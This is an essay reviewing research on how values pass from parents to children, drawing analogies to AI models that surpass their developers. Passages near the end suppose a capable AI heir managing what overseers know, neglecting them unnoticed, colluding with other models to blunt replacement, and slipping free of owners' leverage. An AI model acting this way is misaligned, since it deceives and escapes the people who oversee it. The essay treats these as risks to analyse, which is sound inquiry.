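Parents and children agree most about visible loyalties, such as religious denomination and political party. In 1965 the political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed American high-school seniors and their parents. About three-quarters of the students named the same denomination as their parent. The correlation for party preference was 0.47, and only about 7% of students supported the party opposed to their parent's. Agreement was weaker on particular beliefs. The correlation was about 0.3 for views of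 the Bible and for views on school prayer, and only 0.12 for cynicism about politics.

Degner and Dalege (2013) pooled 131 studies of attitudes towards other social groups and found an average correlation of 0.29 between parents and children. For general values, such as security, achievement or independence, the correlations are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Parents and children are about as alike in party politics as in IQ, and less alike in most other values.

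A correlation between parents' and children's values depends on how families differ from one another, so it doesn't reveal a change that affects all of them equally. If every child in a town were ten points less devout than their parents on a 100-point scale, the correlation would still be perfect. Luria (2024), in *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children*, measured this kind of distance in 142 Israeli families with at least one Modern-Orthodox Jewish parent. The children, aged 18 to 25, held weaker religious values than their religious parents wanted to pass on. The distance was smaller, but still present, where both parents were religious. Most of the families answered advertisements around universities, so they may not be typical.

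### Genes and upbringing

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the variation in an attitude comes from genes by doubling the difference between the two kinds of twins' correlations. If identical twins correlated at 0.65 and fraternal twins at 0.40, genes would account for 2 × (0.65 − 0.40), or 50%, of the variation. The remaining 0.15 of the identical twins' correlation would come from surroundings that twins share, including their parents.

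The genetic share is about 50% for several political attitudes, according to the twin research summarised in *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*. Critics object that identical twins may also be treated more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate this figure. But people also tend to marry others with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike and biases the figure downwards. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues addressed these objections in *Not by Twins Alone* by adding the twins' parents and other siblings to the analysis, and found an even larger genetic share for most attitudes.

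Adoption offers a more direct test, because genes can't explain why adopted children resemble the parents who raised them. Willoughby and colleagues, in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021), studied 394 adoptive and biological families. The children were all over 30, which helps because it had been unclear whether parents' influence outlasts adolescence. Both genes and upbringing contributed to most of the seven attitudes they measured. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing mattered most for egalitarianism and for where people placed themselves politically.

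Swedish records show a similar mixture in people's behavior. *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting* reports that adoptees are more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. *It Runs in the Family* (Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren, 2017), a study of adoptees who stood for political office, found that biological and adoptive parents had equally large effects.

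Genes probably pass on values indirectly, through temperament, such as a taste for novelty or a strong reaction to threats, which makes some values more appealing than others. This mechanism doesn't require the elder to be more capable than the heir, or the gap in capability to be small. A brilliant daughter can inherit her father's caution as easily as a dull one can. It does require elder and heir to have the same kind of mind, and whether AI models have any equivalent of this mechanism is a separate question from the size of the gap.

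Upbringing may matter more than the share of variation that researchers assign to it suggests. These studies explain differences between people, and nearly everyone in them grew up with a language, years of care and adults who objected to stealing. An influence that all children receive produces no differences, so it doesn't appear in the results. The studies therefore can't show what an heir without any such childhood would be like.

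### Early dependence

Small children depend on adults for food, safety and most of what they know, and they pick up many of the adults' standards before they can argue against them. The elder has to be more capable for this to work, but only at the start, because standards that have become habits may remain after the child catches up.

A child learns not to hit people before he is strong enough to do much damage. With AI this order is partly reversed, because a language model already contains more knowledge of most subjects than any of its developers has when they begin to train its behavior. But a model in training also depends on its developers more completely than a child does on its parents, since they can rewrite it directly. Human childhood gives little guidance on how to weigh these two differences against each other.

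### Teaching and example

An heir who learns a value from an elder has to recognise the value and then want to adopt it. *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (2021) separates these two steps. It finds that children from more political homes are better at identifying their parents' views but no more eager to share them. Children who feel close to their parents want to be like them but are no better at knowing what they think.

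More educated children are no better at identifying their parents' affiliation, and they seem more likely to reject what they believe it to be. Education is only a rough measure of ability, and it also brings new friends and ideas. Still, the result suggests that being better able to understand an elder doesn't by itself lead to agreement.

Warmth seems to help whether or not the elder is impressive. *One way or another…or both* (Maratia and Crocetti, 2024) surveyed 809 Italian adolescents and their parents twice, a year apart, about policies for integrating migrants. Fathers' attitudes in the first survey predicted their children's attitudes in the second, but mothers' attitudes did not. This link was stronger for adolescents who felt well supported by their fathers. Where fathers were left-wing and politically engaged, the children also influenced them.

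A parent can set an example without being more capable than the child. A mother who returns extra change at a shop demonstrates honesty to her son even if he is better at arithmetic. Teaching by example can therefore still work when the child is far more capable, but correction depends on oversight, so it fails once the mother can't follow her son's financial accounts.

In *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, McElreath and Strimling call the evidence on how much children copy their parents in particular ambiguous. Parents and children also live among the same neighbours and read much the same news, so they might agree without either having taught the other.

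### Shared surroundings

Work is one example of these shared surroundings. The sociologist Melvin Kohn argued that people who make their own decisions at work come to value independence and encourage it in their children. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* (Burger, Mele and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on families in St Paul, Minnesota, whom researchers had followed since 1988. Parents with more independent jobs cared more about interesting work for its own sake. Their children tended to share this value and, by their late thirties, to have more independent jobs themselves.

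An earlier analysis of the same families, which Burger and colleagues cite, found that parents and children agreed most about work when the children were in their late thirties. If parents' lessons simply faded, agreement should have been strongest in adolescence. One explanation is that by then the children had careers and families of their own and faced problems their parents had faced at the same age.

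Similar circumstances can help heirs keep their elders' values even when the elders aren't more capable, but a capability gap can weaken this effect indirectly. A daughter who far surpasses her parents may move to another city, work among people unlike them and rarely face the problems that made thrift seem sensible at home. A new AI model starts out in much the same job as its predecessor, but its circumstances have far less in common with those of the people who trained it.

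### Parents, peers and institutions

When parents fail to pass on a value, children may still pick it up from teachers, friends or a church. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) includes both routes in a simple model. Each person holds one of two traits, such as being religious or secular, and has one child, who starts with neither.

Let *q* be the share of the population that is religious. Religious parents put in an effort *d₁*, measured as their chance of passing on their trait directly, and secular parents put in an effort *d₂*. If the parent fails, the child copies a random member of the population. The religious share then changes in one generation by

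*q*(1 − *q*)(*d₁* − *d₂*)

Suppose that 20% of people are religious, and that religious parents pass on their outlook directly 60% of the time and secular parents 10% of the time. Among their children, the religious share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 percentage points, to 28%. About half of these religious children come from secular homes, because there are four times as many secular homes and most children in them get their outlook from chance encounters.

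The religious share won't necessarily keep rising until everyone is religious. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents judge a child's life by their own preferences and not the child's, which they call "imperfect empathy", so all parents want to pass on their own trait. But parents in a majority can make less effort, because their child will probably pick up the trait anyway. Minorities persist in this model because they try harder. If each group's effort shrinks in proportion as its share of the population grows, then with the efforts above, the religious share settles at 60%, where both kinds of parent succeed directly 30% of the time.

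If the two efforts are equal, the share doesn't change, even when both are zero. A population can therefore keep its values even if individual parents have no influence, as long as children copy somebody who already holds them. So a low correlation between parents and children doesn't show that a society is losing its values. But a family that is almost alone in its beliefs can rely only on its own effort. People might end up in that position if AI models learned mostly from other AI models.

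The model leaves out children's temperaments and doesn't let them combine the two traits, invent a third, or consider whether a trait suits them. It also leaves out differences in ability, so a child who sees through all her parents' arguments is just as easy to persuade as one who believes everything they say.

### When is an elder worth copying?

The anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested that elders serve as models and authorities when society changes slowly, but seem out of date when it changes fast. In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, developed mathematical models of when copying others is beneficial. A related model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows the basic trade-off in copying. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) uses a version of Rogers's model.

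Everyone in the model chooses between two actions. The right one earns a payoff β and the wrong one loses the same amount. People can pay a cost κ to find out which is right, or copy a random member of the previous generation for nothing. Between generations there is a chance Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. Copying works well if the person copied had checked recently, but if everyone copies, nobody checks. The population therefore settles where copying and checking pay equally well, and the share who copy is

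(κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

Suppose the right action is worth 10 and finding it oneself uses up 4 of that. If the chance of a shock is 10%, about 83% of people copy. If the chance is 30%, only 36% do. At 40% or above nobody copies, because finding the right action oneself is then the better choice.

Copying in this model saves effort but doesn't make people better off on average. Everyone earns 6, the same as if nobody copied. Boyd and Richerson found that this result depends on how simple the learners are. According to *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources*, copying benefits the whole population once people can learn in more sophisticated ways, such as by combining copying with their own experience.

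Living to an old age can be evidence that someone is worth copying. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) adds age groups to Rogers's model. If good habits help people survive, those with bad habits die sooner, so the old are more likely to have good habits. In one comparison, about 98% of the population learned by copying when good habits improved survival, but only 38% did when good habits improved fertility instead.

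In the simulations, older people were better adapted when the environment was stable and good habits were important for survival but hard to acquire. But a preference for copying the old evolved only when copying was prone to error. The advantage of age also takes time to build up, and an AI model that its maker replaces after ten weeks has not had to survive for long.

### Tradition and a changing climate

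Giuliano and Nunn tested whether people value tradition less if their ancestors' surroundings were less stable. They used records such as tree rings and ice cores to estimate the climate in each region for seventy 20-year generations, from the year 500 to 1900, and measured how much it varied from one generation to the next. They then matched people alive today to the regions where their ancestors lived.

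Across 75 countries, people whose ancestors lived in more variable climates said that tradition mattered less to them. An increase of one standard deviation in climate variability was associated with a modest but not trivial drop of about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Countries differ in many other ways, so Giuliano and Nunn also compared descendants of immigrants living in the same American cities. Those with ancestors from more variable climates were less likely to marry within their own group or to speak its language at home. The pattern for language was similar among Indigenous groups in the United States and Canada.

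Some of these results are disputed. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the article's description of its methods with its code and reported 26 coding mistakes. After they corrected those they could, 9 of the 17 main individual-level estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. Giuliano and Nunn replied in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024) that most of the supposed mistakes were deliberate choices and that their conclusions hold. For example, the replication drops people who live outside metropolitan areas, which removes most of the Indigenous sample.

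The immigrant results hold up better than the headline count suggests. In the replicators' corrected figures, the overall link between climate and speaking a foreign language at home disappears for most groups. But among children who live with their parents, those with ancestors from variable climates are still clearly less likely to speak a parent's foreign language. This is the more direct test of whether heirs keep what their elders have, so the theory has reasonable support, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

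If the theory is right, heirs should keep less of their elders' way of life when their own world is very different. An AI system's world differs from ours more than one human generation's world differs from the next one's. A model can run as thousands of copies at once and has no old age to save for, so many human customs solve problems it doesn't have.

### When the heir learns more easily

An obvious objection to applying these models to AI is that they hold the learner's ability fixed. In Giuliano and Nunn's version, finding the right answer costs everyone the same amount, in every generation. But a much more capable heir could presumably find it more cheaply, and lowering κ in the formula shows what would follow. With a payoff of 10 for the right action, these are the shares who copy their elders:

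| Chance of a shock between generations | Learning costs 4 | Learning costs 1 | Learning costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 91% | 0% |
| 5% | 92% | 53% | 0% |
| 10% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Copying stops once the burden of learning falls to Δβ, so an heir can have good reason to ignore its elders even if the world has barely changed. Of the mechanisms, the heir's own judgement that elders are worth copying therefore looks the most vulnerable to a large gap in capability. A gap confined to one domain, as with the violinist and his teacher, would undermine that judgement only in that domain.

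Short generations, by contrast, favor copying. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a shock over a human generation of 25 years. If AI models succeed one another every two and a half months, the chance of a shock between one model and the next is only about 0.6%. Even with a learning cost of 0.1, about 43% of models would then copy their predecessors. This assumes AI doesn't speed up change in the world, which it may well do.

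The larger difficulty is that these models describe knowledge better than values. They assume that one action is right and that a clever enough learner can discover which. That assumption makes sense for a way of preparing maize, and perhaps for thrift, which is partly advice about avoiding hardship, but much less clearly for kindness to strangers. An heir could work out exactly what people give up and achieve by being kind without learning whether to care about the strangers. Greater ability therefore gives the heir a reason to drop its elders' advice, but not necessarily their aims.

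An heir can also copy its elders and add learning of its own. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* describes this strategy, which is called critical social learning. For example, a daughter might start with her parents' habits and change those that work badly for her. A far more capable heir could test its elders' values very thoroughly, and would keep those that passed its own tests. Which values passed would depend on what the heir already cared about when it began testing, and therefore on the mechanisms that had shaped it before then.

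## What happens to family values when children surpass their parents in most of daily life?

Some children overtake their parents in most of daily life while their parents are still raising them, rather than when their parents are old. When a family moves abroad, a ten-year-old may soon be the one who reads the bank's letters, talks to the landlord and knows what the school expects. Her lead comes largely from one skill, the new language, but it extends to many areas because so much of adult life depends on it.

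The sociologists Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut use the term dissonant acculturation for families in which children learn a new country's language and customs well ahead of their parents. They expected these parents and children to talk less, quarrel more and go through role reversal, in which parents depend on their children's knowledge for important decisions and lose authority over them. Two of their books draw on a study of 5,262 teenagers and their parents, mostly in San Diego, Miami and Fort Lauderdale, according to Migration Information Source. But *Parent and Child Fluency in a Common Language* (Schofield, Beaumont and colleagues, 2012) points out that Portes and Rumbaut had no numerical measure of role reversal and relied on interviews to detect it.

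### What do immigrants' children keep?

Telzer, Yuen and colleagues (2016), in *Filling Gaps in the Acculturation Gap-Distress Model*, surveyed 428 Mexican-American teenagers in Los Angeles, aged about 15, and one parent or other carer of each. Most of the teenagers were born in the United States to at least one parent from Mexico. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Teenagers | Parents |
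|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Enjoyment of American customs | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Enjoyment of Mexican customs | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Duty to family | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The teenagers had lost some of their parents' language and customs but still accepted a duty to help and respect the family. Parents rated how much they wanted their child to take on duties like looking after siblings and supporting parents in old age, and the teenagers accepted these duties to about the same degree.

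However, the parents who cared most about duty were barely more likely than others to have dutiful children (the correlation was only 0.13). The teenagers seem to have kept a standard that their whole community shared, more than their own parents' version of it. Their friends may have helped, because 62% of the students at one of their schools and 94% at the other were Latino. The result might be different for a child with no classmates from a similar background.

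A larger lead in English didn't reliably go with a weaker sense of duty. Teenagers born in Mexico led their parents in English by 2.3 points, yet they rated duty almost exactly as their parents did. In the families with the least education and the lowest-status jobs, teenagers had the same lead but rated duty 0.2 points lower than their parents did. The parents' low status therefore looks like a better explanation for this small loss than the gap in English, although the two groups overlap.

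Status is just as hard to separate from other causes when researchers compare immigrants from different countries. Portes and Rivas (2011) note in *The adaptation of migrant children* that Asian Americans tend to be the children of highly educated migrants, while many Hispanic parents are manual workers. A difference between these groups could therefore come from money or schooling rather than from how far the children have surpassed their parents.

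### Does the gap cause conflict?

According to *Epidemiological research on parent–child conflict in the United States*, the idea that such gaps cause distress came from clinical work with Cuban immigrant families. Families who go to a clinic usually have problems already, so this work is a poor basis for a general rule.

In 2010 Telzer reviewed 36 studies and found no good evidence that families suffer when children take to the new culture faster than their parents. Studies more consistently found problems when children were less attached to the old culture than their parents were. Teenagers who thought there was a wide gap between themselves and their parents also tended to have more problems, but gaps measured by questioning parents and children separately often had no such link. Teenagers who are already quarrelling with their parents may well exaggerate the gap.

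The Los Angeles survey's findings were consistent with the review's. Telzer and colleagues ran 50 tests of whether a mismatch between parent and child was associated with conflict, low grades or other problems, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Teenagers who kept up their Spanish and their sense of duty reported more support from their families, regardless of their parents' scores. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't show whether these attachments led to family support or the reverse.

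Schofield and colleagues filmed 674 Mexican-origin children in California, aged about 11, in a 20-minute discussion with each parent. Trained observers rated how often the child tried to control the parent and succeeded. The children were well ahead of their parents in English, but their average dominance score was below 3 on a nine-point scale. This kind of role reversal was therefore uncommon, at least at that age and on camera.

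Children with better English were no more dominant than the others. Children with better Spanish were less dominant, especially if their parents also spoke it well, even after the researchers controlled for income and parents' education. The effects were small, and good Spanish may just be a sign of a more traditional home. Still, the pattern suggests that parents lose more authority when they and their child no longer share a language they both speak well than when the child gets better at English.

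In *Shared Language Erosion*, Cox, deSouza and colleagues (2021) explain conflict in immigrant families mainly by this loss. A boy who learns about science, money and sex at school, in English, may speak his parents' language well enough to discuss dinner but not these subjects. His parents then can't pass on what they know about the things he most needs advice on. In the research group's own data, more than 40% of Latino immigrant teenagers reported high levels of misunderstanding with their parents. But the article argues mainly from earlier studies and doesn't test whether lost language matters more than a difference in values.

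If this explanation is right, the heir's greater ability does less damage when the heir can still explain itself in terms the elder understands. This would be modestly encouraging for AI, since developers can train a model to explain its work in plain language. However, a fluent explanation can be false, as the experience of children who interpret for their parents shows.

### Children who interpret for their parents

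*Hidden care* (Narchal and Hembrow, 2024) reports interviews with 14 people in Sydney who began interpreting for their parents between the ages of 7 and 16. Several did far more than translate. One man decided how much to offer for the family's house, because his parents didn't understand how buying a home worked in Australia. A woman made decisions for her parents about "everything", and they accepted what she chose.

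Most of them had kept their parents' sense of duty. They described missing homework, friends and holidays to be available, and several said they helped in return for their parents' sacrifices. Yet all 14 had softened or filtered distressing news. One woman wanted her father to live longer, but he was reluctant to have medical treatment, so she and her brothers agreed to "just tell him what we wanted him to know" and left out many of the risks.

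The father had passed on his values to a daughter who cared about him, but he could no longer oversee her. He had lost control of his own medical decision and had no way of noticing. This kind of loyalty might be the more realistic danger from a capable and well-meaning heir, because concern for an elder's welfare can give the heir good reasons to manage what the elder knows.

The sample was small, and the researchers found people through flyers and personal contacts. Adults who had broken with their parents were probably less likely to take part, so the interviews can't show how often children keep their sense of duty.

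*Youth as contested sites of culture* (Renzaho, Dhingra and Georgeou, 2017) reports more conflict. In 14 focus groups with 164 recent migrants to Sydney, participants described children who avoided relatives, stayed in their rooms and challenged their parents' rules. Most participants were parents, and the young adults spoke in front of their elders, so the parents' view probably dominates. Participants thought the children's English and grasp of Australian institutions had weakened parental authority. They also blamed Australian law, which protects children from physical punishment. That protection comes from the new environment rather than the children's abilities, since a child who spoke no English would have it too.

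South Korean families in which only the mother is an immigrant make a useful comparison, because the father knows the country as well as the child does. For *Family Assistance Experiences of Adolescents in Marriage Immigrant Families*, Jeong and Bang (2025) interviewed ten teenagers from such families. The teenagers helped their mothers with written Korean, but didn't find it a burden when their fathers shared the work. Some fathers also told them to be considerate because their mother had come to Korea alone. One girl resented this a little but still helped. A mother whose children have overtaken her may keep more of her standing when an adult they haven't overtaken supports her.

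### The first generation at school

When a country introduces mass schooling, many parents who never learned to read raise children who can. The demographer John Caldwell argued in 1980 that this changes the family's economy and, with it, the morality that governs relations between old and young. Before mass schooling, children worked for their elders. Once they go to school they work less and cost more, so wealth begins to flow from parents to children instead of the other way round. Caldwell thought this was the main reason birth rates began to fall when they did.

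In Caldwell's theory, schools influence children's values in a way that has little to do with how capable the children become. Carter, in *What Is Meant, and Measured, by "Education"?*, quotes his claim that national school systems replace "family moralities" with a new "community morality", and that in developing countries they spread the values of the Western middle class. On this account, children drift from their parents because schools teach them different values, so a pupil who learned nothing useful might drift just as far.

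Evidence from a rural community in Nepal, where mass schooling had only begun to spread, gives some support for this. *The effects of children's schooling on fertility limitation* reports that children's schooling strongly affected how many children their parents wanted and whether they limited births. The parents' own schooling had a weaker and less consistent effect. So heirs can change their elders' values. But wanting a smaller family isn't the same as losing authority over it, and parents who already wanted fewer children may have been more eager to send them to school.

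Carter objects that Caldwell treats schooling as if it taught the same values to passive pupils everywhere. He also doubts that school tests measure what people can do in daily life. In a study by the anthropologist Jean Lave, Californian adults averaged 59% on an arithmetic test but got 98% of similar calculations right while shopping. Parents who never went to school may likewise manage their affairs better than a test would suggest, so the gap in ability between them and their children may be narrower than the difference in schooling implies.

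A randomised trial in Kenya gives much stronger evidence about the effects of additional schooling. In 2001 a Dutch charity offered sixth-grade girls at 34 randomly chosen primary schools in Busia, a poor district, scholarships if they scored in the top 15% on the year's final exam. Another 35 schools served as a comparison. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) followed up 1,387 girls from both groups when they were 17 to 21. Those from the scholarship schools still scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests, and about 39% of them had been to secondary school, compared with 30% of the others.

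The young women in the scholarship group were also less willing to accept authority. Their support for a man's right to beat his wife and children was about a quarter lower than in the comparison group. They agreed less with the statement that people should show more respect for authority, and more with the statement that citizens should question their leaders. In the scholarship group, 1.8% had married with their parents involved in choosing the husband, compared with 4.2% in the comparison group. Most of the women were still single, so this last result rests on few marriages and is fairly weak.

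Religion remained almost universally important in both groups, and the scholarship girls were no less attached to their own ethnic group than the other girls were, and possibly more. This fits badly with the idea that pupils absorb whatever their schools teach. The young women became less deferential even though Kenyan schools demanded strict obedience, often with physical punishment, and they kept their ethnic loyalty even though the curriculum taught pupils to put the nation before the tribe.

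The schools were assigned at random, so differences in the parents' status can't explain these results. The prize money can't either, since the main effects also appeared among girls who had little chance of winning. But a lead of 0.2 standard deviations is only about 3 points on an IQ-style scale, which seems too small for the girls to have simply outgrown their parents' judgement. New friends and exposure to life beyond the village are more plausible causes, particularly as many Kenyan secondary schools are boarding schools. The trial also compared more schooling with less, so it can't show what happens when a family sends its first child to school.

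The trial suggests that ordinary surveys underestimate the effect of schooling on obedience. Among girls in the comparison schools, those with higher test scores were only slightly less satisfied with political authority. In the trial, Friedman and colleagues estimated an effect about six times as large. Their explanation is that girls who dislike taking orders leave these strict schools earlier, so the ones who remain are unusually obedient to begin with.

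### Parents with an intellectual disability

An intellectual disability usually means an IQ below about 70 and difficulty managing everyday life. Many children of parents with this disability overtake them in reading, handling money, planning and dealing with officials, often while still at primary school. This is the closest human case to an heir who is more capable in every domain. By the earlier estimate, about 18% of children whose parents score 70 would score at least 30 points higher than their parents.

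Tim and Wendy Booth interviewed 30 adults about their childhoods for *Growing Up with Parents Who Have Learning Difficulties* (1998), which uses the usual British term for intellectual disabilities. Most were still close to their parents. The Booths attributed many of the families' problems to poverty, hostility and poor support rather than to the parents' limitations. Some of the 30 had learning difficulties themselves, so not all of them were far more capable than their parents.

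Later research hasn't produced a much clearer answer. Collings and Llewellyn (2012) reviewed it in *Children of Parents with Intellectual Disability* and found inconclusive evidence on how the children develop, but frequent reports of bullying, stigma and social exclusion. A boy whose classmates mock his mother might become ashamed of her or fiercely protective, and we couldn't learn much from either reaction about how being cleverer than her affects him. To isolate the effect of the gap in ability, researchers would need to compare these families with equally poor and stigmatised families whose parents have no disability.

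The interviews are good evidence that affection can survive a very broad gap in ability. They are much weaker evidence about values, because a daughter can love her father without sharing his religion or asking his opinion. Courts remove children from parents with intellectual disabilities far more often than from other parents, so the families that stay together are probably the ones that were coping best.

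### Does the more able sibling drift further?

Siblings have the same parents, the same class background and usually the same neighbourhood, so comparing them removes much of what makes the other cases hard to interpret. If ability itself causes people to diverge from their parents' values, the more able of two siblings should tend to diverge more.

Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this question in *Predicting Political Beliefs with Polygenic Scores for Cognitive Performance and Educational Attainment*, a study of more than 300 biological and adoptive families. A polygenic score adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants, in this case those linked to doing well on mental tests or staying longer in education. Chance decides which variants each child inherits from a parent, so a difference in score between full siblings can't come from how the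 family lives. Siblings with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. The same was true of siblings with higher measured IQs, even after the researchers allowed for socioeconomic differences.

This finding shows the direction in which more able siblings differ, but not whether they end up further from their parents. Suppose the parents score 40 on a 100-point scale of liberalism, one child scores 45 and the more able child scores 50. The more able child is further from the parents. But if the parents score 60 and the children score 55 and 60, the more able child is closer. A direct test would compare each child's distance from the parents, in both liberal and conservative families.

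The comparison also doesn't remove every effect of environment. Abler siblings are more likely to go to university, where they meet people unlike their parents, and controls for income and education only partly account for this. The gaps between siblings are also small, averaging about 12 IQ points given the usual correlation of 0.47 between siblings' scores, so the study doesn't show what a lead of 50 points would do.

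In both the sibling study and the Kenyan trial, people with more ability or schooling had less respect for authority as such. But the Kenyan women kept their religion and ethnic loyalty, and the teenagers in Los Angeles kept their sense of duty to their families. Obedience may therefore be more fragile than attachment, although these studies measured different things in very different places. This would be awkward for AI, because a corrigible system has to keep accepting correction from people it has overtaken, which is closer to obedience than to affection.

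### Other adults could step in

The children in all of these cases had overtaken their parents, but not everyone else. A hospital could have called a professional interpreter, who would have told the reluctant father about the risks of his treatment. The parents who let their son bid for a house could have asked a lawyer whether the price was sensible. Children of parents with intellectual disabilities often have grandparents, teachers or social workers who can see through their excuses. These adults can correct a child directly, and a child who knows they might find out has a reason to behave well even when her parents would never notice.

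The children were also humans raised by humans. Even the woman who made every decision for her parents had first depended on them for years. She was ahead in things her parents could in principle have learned, and they could still judge character and recognise kindness as well as any other adults. These families are therefore no guide to whether values would pass to an heir that isn't human, or to one so capable that even teachers, doctors and lawyers couldn't check its work.

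## What authority do elders keep when their heirs surpass them at everything?

An elder can have a say over an heir for at least four reasons. The elder may know more, or own something the heir needs, such as a farm. The elder may hold an office or a customary right, as kings and parents do. And normally only the elder can say what he or she wants. A surgeon who knows far more than her father about hips still has to ask him whether he wants a new one.

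Elders can't base their authority on superior knowledge once their heirs are better at everything. Claims based on ownership, office or the elder's wishes don't obviously depend on ability, so people would have to rely on those claims if their successor were a far more capable AI. Whether that would work depends on why heirs respect such claims.

### Knowing more

In 1970 the anthropologists Robert Maxwell and Philip Silverman used ethnographers' descriptions of 26 societies to test whether useful knowledge earns old people respect. They rated how much information the old controlled in each society, for instance by teaching or giving advice, and how well other people treated them. People tended to treat the old better in societies where the old controlled more information. The comparison can't show that controlling information earns respect, since people may also consult the old because they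 already respect them.

Elders can keep some authority by controlling information, even when their heirs know more than they do. If only the old men know the words of a ritual, a brilliant young man still has to ask them. But a language model has already read much of what people have written, so people can withhold little from it except what nobody wrote down. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, points out that a more capable software agent can infer more from a company's code but can't infer a decision that left no trace. For example, an engineer might be the only person who remembers promising a customer never to change a certain feature. The agent then has a reason to ask her, but only until she has told it about the promise.

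The encyclopedia article *Status of Older People* describes the best-known theory of how elders lose standing. Donald Cowgill and Lowell Holmes argued in 1972 that older people lose status when a society moves from farm and craft work within families to industry. Cowgill later blamed economic development, city life, mass education and medical technology. With mass education, young people can read and no longer depend on the old for knowledge. Medical technology keeps more people alive into old age, where they compete with the young for jobs.

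*Revisiting Cowgill's modernisation theory* (Rudnev and Vauclair, 2024) reviews tests of the theory, which have given conflicting results. Cowgill and Holmes relied on evidence from 14 societies. A 1974 study of 31 countries found that older people's employment position worsened early in modernisation but seemed to recover later. A 2015 study of 25 European countries found that older people had higher status in the more modern ones, perhaps because richer states pay pensions and forbid age discrimination.

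Rudnev and Vauclair's own test used answers from nearly 80,000 people in 58 countries about how most people in their country view the position of those over 70. It adjusted for how the same people rated those in their forties. Older people had lower status in more modern countries, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation was −0.91 among post-communist countries but close to zero among Muslim countries.

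Most of the overall link came from the share of older people in the population. This fits Cowgill's theory as a whole but gives little support to the part that matters here, the claim that elders lose standing because the young come to know more. Countries with more schooling also tend to have older populations, so the causes are hard to separate. Still, if pensions and laws restore some of the status the old have lost, elders can keep a place in society after their knowledge has gone out of date.

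### Owning what heirs need

Before state pensions, an ageing farmer could hand his land to a younger person in return for food and lodging for life. Gaunt (1983), in *The property and kin relationships of retired farmers*, studies such families across northern and central Europe. The farmer risked neglect once the heir had the farm. A wooden club hangs at each of the three gates of the German town of Jüterbog, with a verse recommending its use on anyone who gives his children his bread and then goes hungry himself. Kulturhistorisches Archiv Jüterbog's *Spruch mit Keule am Dammtor* records a local historian's view that the clubs originally stood for the town court's power to try serious crimes, and that somebody added the verse later.

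The simplest way for elders to keep authority over their heirs is to keep their property until death. *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) models a parent who keeps wealth she can leave in a will and makes each child's share depend on how that child behaves. Suppose a widow with a son and a daughter owns a house. The daughter knows that if she stops visiting, her mother can leave the house to the son. The threat is weaker when a widow has only one child, because few people would rather leave their house to a stranger than to their only child.

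Data on older Americans fitted the model. Children visited and phoned more when their parents had more wealth to leave, but only in families with at least two children. Later studies in the United States and Japan have had mixed results. Even if the original finding is right, it covers only visits and phone calls, and children who visit because they hope to inherit may not have taken on any of their parents' values.

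A farmer who had signed over his land could no longer withhold it from his heir, but in Sweden he still had legal protection, as Lundh and Olsson (2002) explain in *The institution of retirement on Scanian estates in the nineteenth century*. In the Middle Ages, a retired couple gave up the use of their land but owned it for life, and could take it back if the heir mismanaged it or failed to support them. By the middle of the eighteenth century, ownership passed to the heir as soon as both sides signed, but the law treated the transfer as a conditional gift, so the farmer could reclaim the land if the heir broke the agreement. The two sides also registered the contract as a mortgage on the farm, so any buyer had to keep supporting the old couple.

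Not everyone in the Swedish countryside had this protection:

| Group | What they could hand over | What they could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who owned their land | The farm | A contract, and the right to reclaim the farm |
| Tenants on noble estates | A tenancy, if the estate owner agreed | A contract, usually on worse terms |
| Landless labourers | Nothing | Their children's duty, a kind employer or poor relief |

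Tenancy agreements often allowed the estate owner to evict a widow a year after her husband's death. Estate owners did have a reason to let tenants arrange their retirement, because otherwise the estate might have to pay for their poor relief. But farmers who owned their land usually secured considerably better retirement terms. Their children are unlikely to have loved them more, but these farmers were probably also richer, which may explain part of the difference.

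Courts in other parts of Europe enforced similar bargains. In Renaissance Leuven, a sick widow called Yde gave her property to Arnt, who promised to look after her but left her in need. Her neighbours testified that she had often begged them for help, and the court ended the contract and took the property away from Arnt. The court ruled against an old man in the same town who had moved in with his nephew, a butcher, and could not stand the smell of the slaughterhouse. It found that the nephew was taking excellent care of him.

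Yde won because her neighbours could tell that she was going hungry, and because Arnt, though stronger than a sick widow, was not stronger than the court. Neither condition is sure to hold with an heir that is better than everyone at everything. It might neglect its elders in ways no neighbour would notice, such as managing their savings slightly in its own favour. A court could enforce its ruling only if it had some power that the heir lacked.

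People own things that AI systems need, including chips, power stations and the money to pay for both. A company can also replace one model with another, much as a widow with two children can leave her house to either. The threat of replacement weakens if the models cooperate, as siblings do when they agree to share the house whatever the will says. Ownership also gives people less leverage as AI systems take over running the power stations and bank accounts, because owners will find it difficult to withhold property they can't operate without the systems' help.

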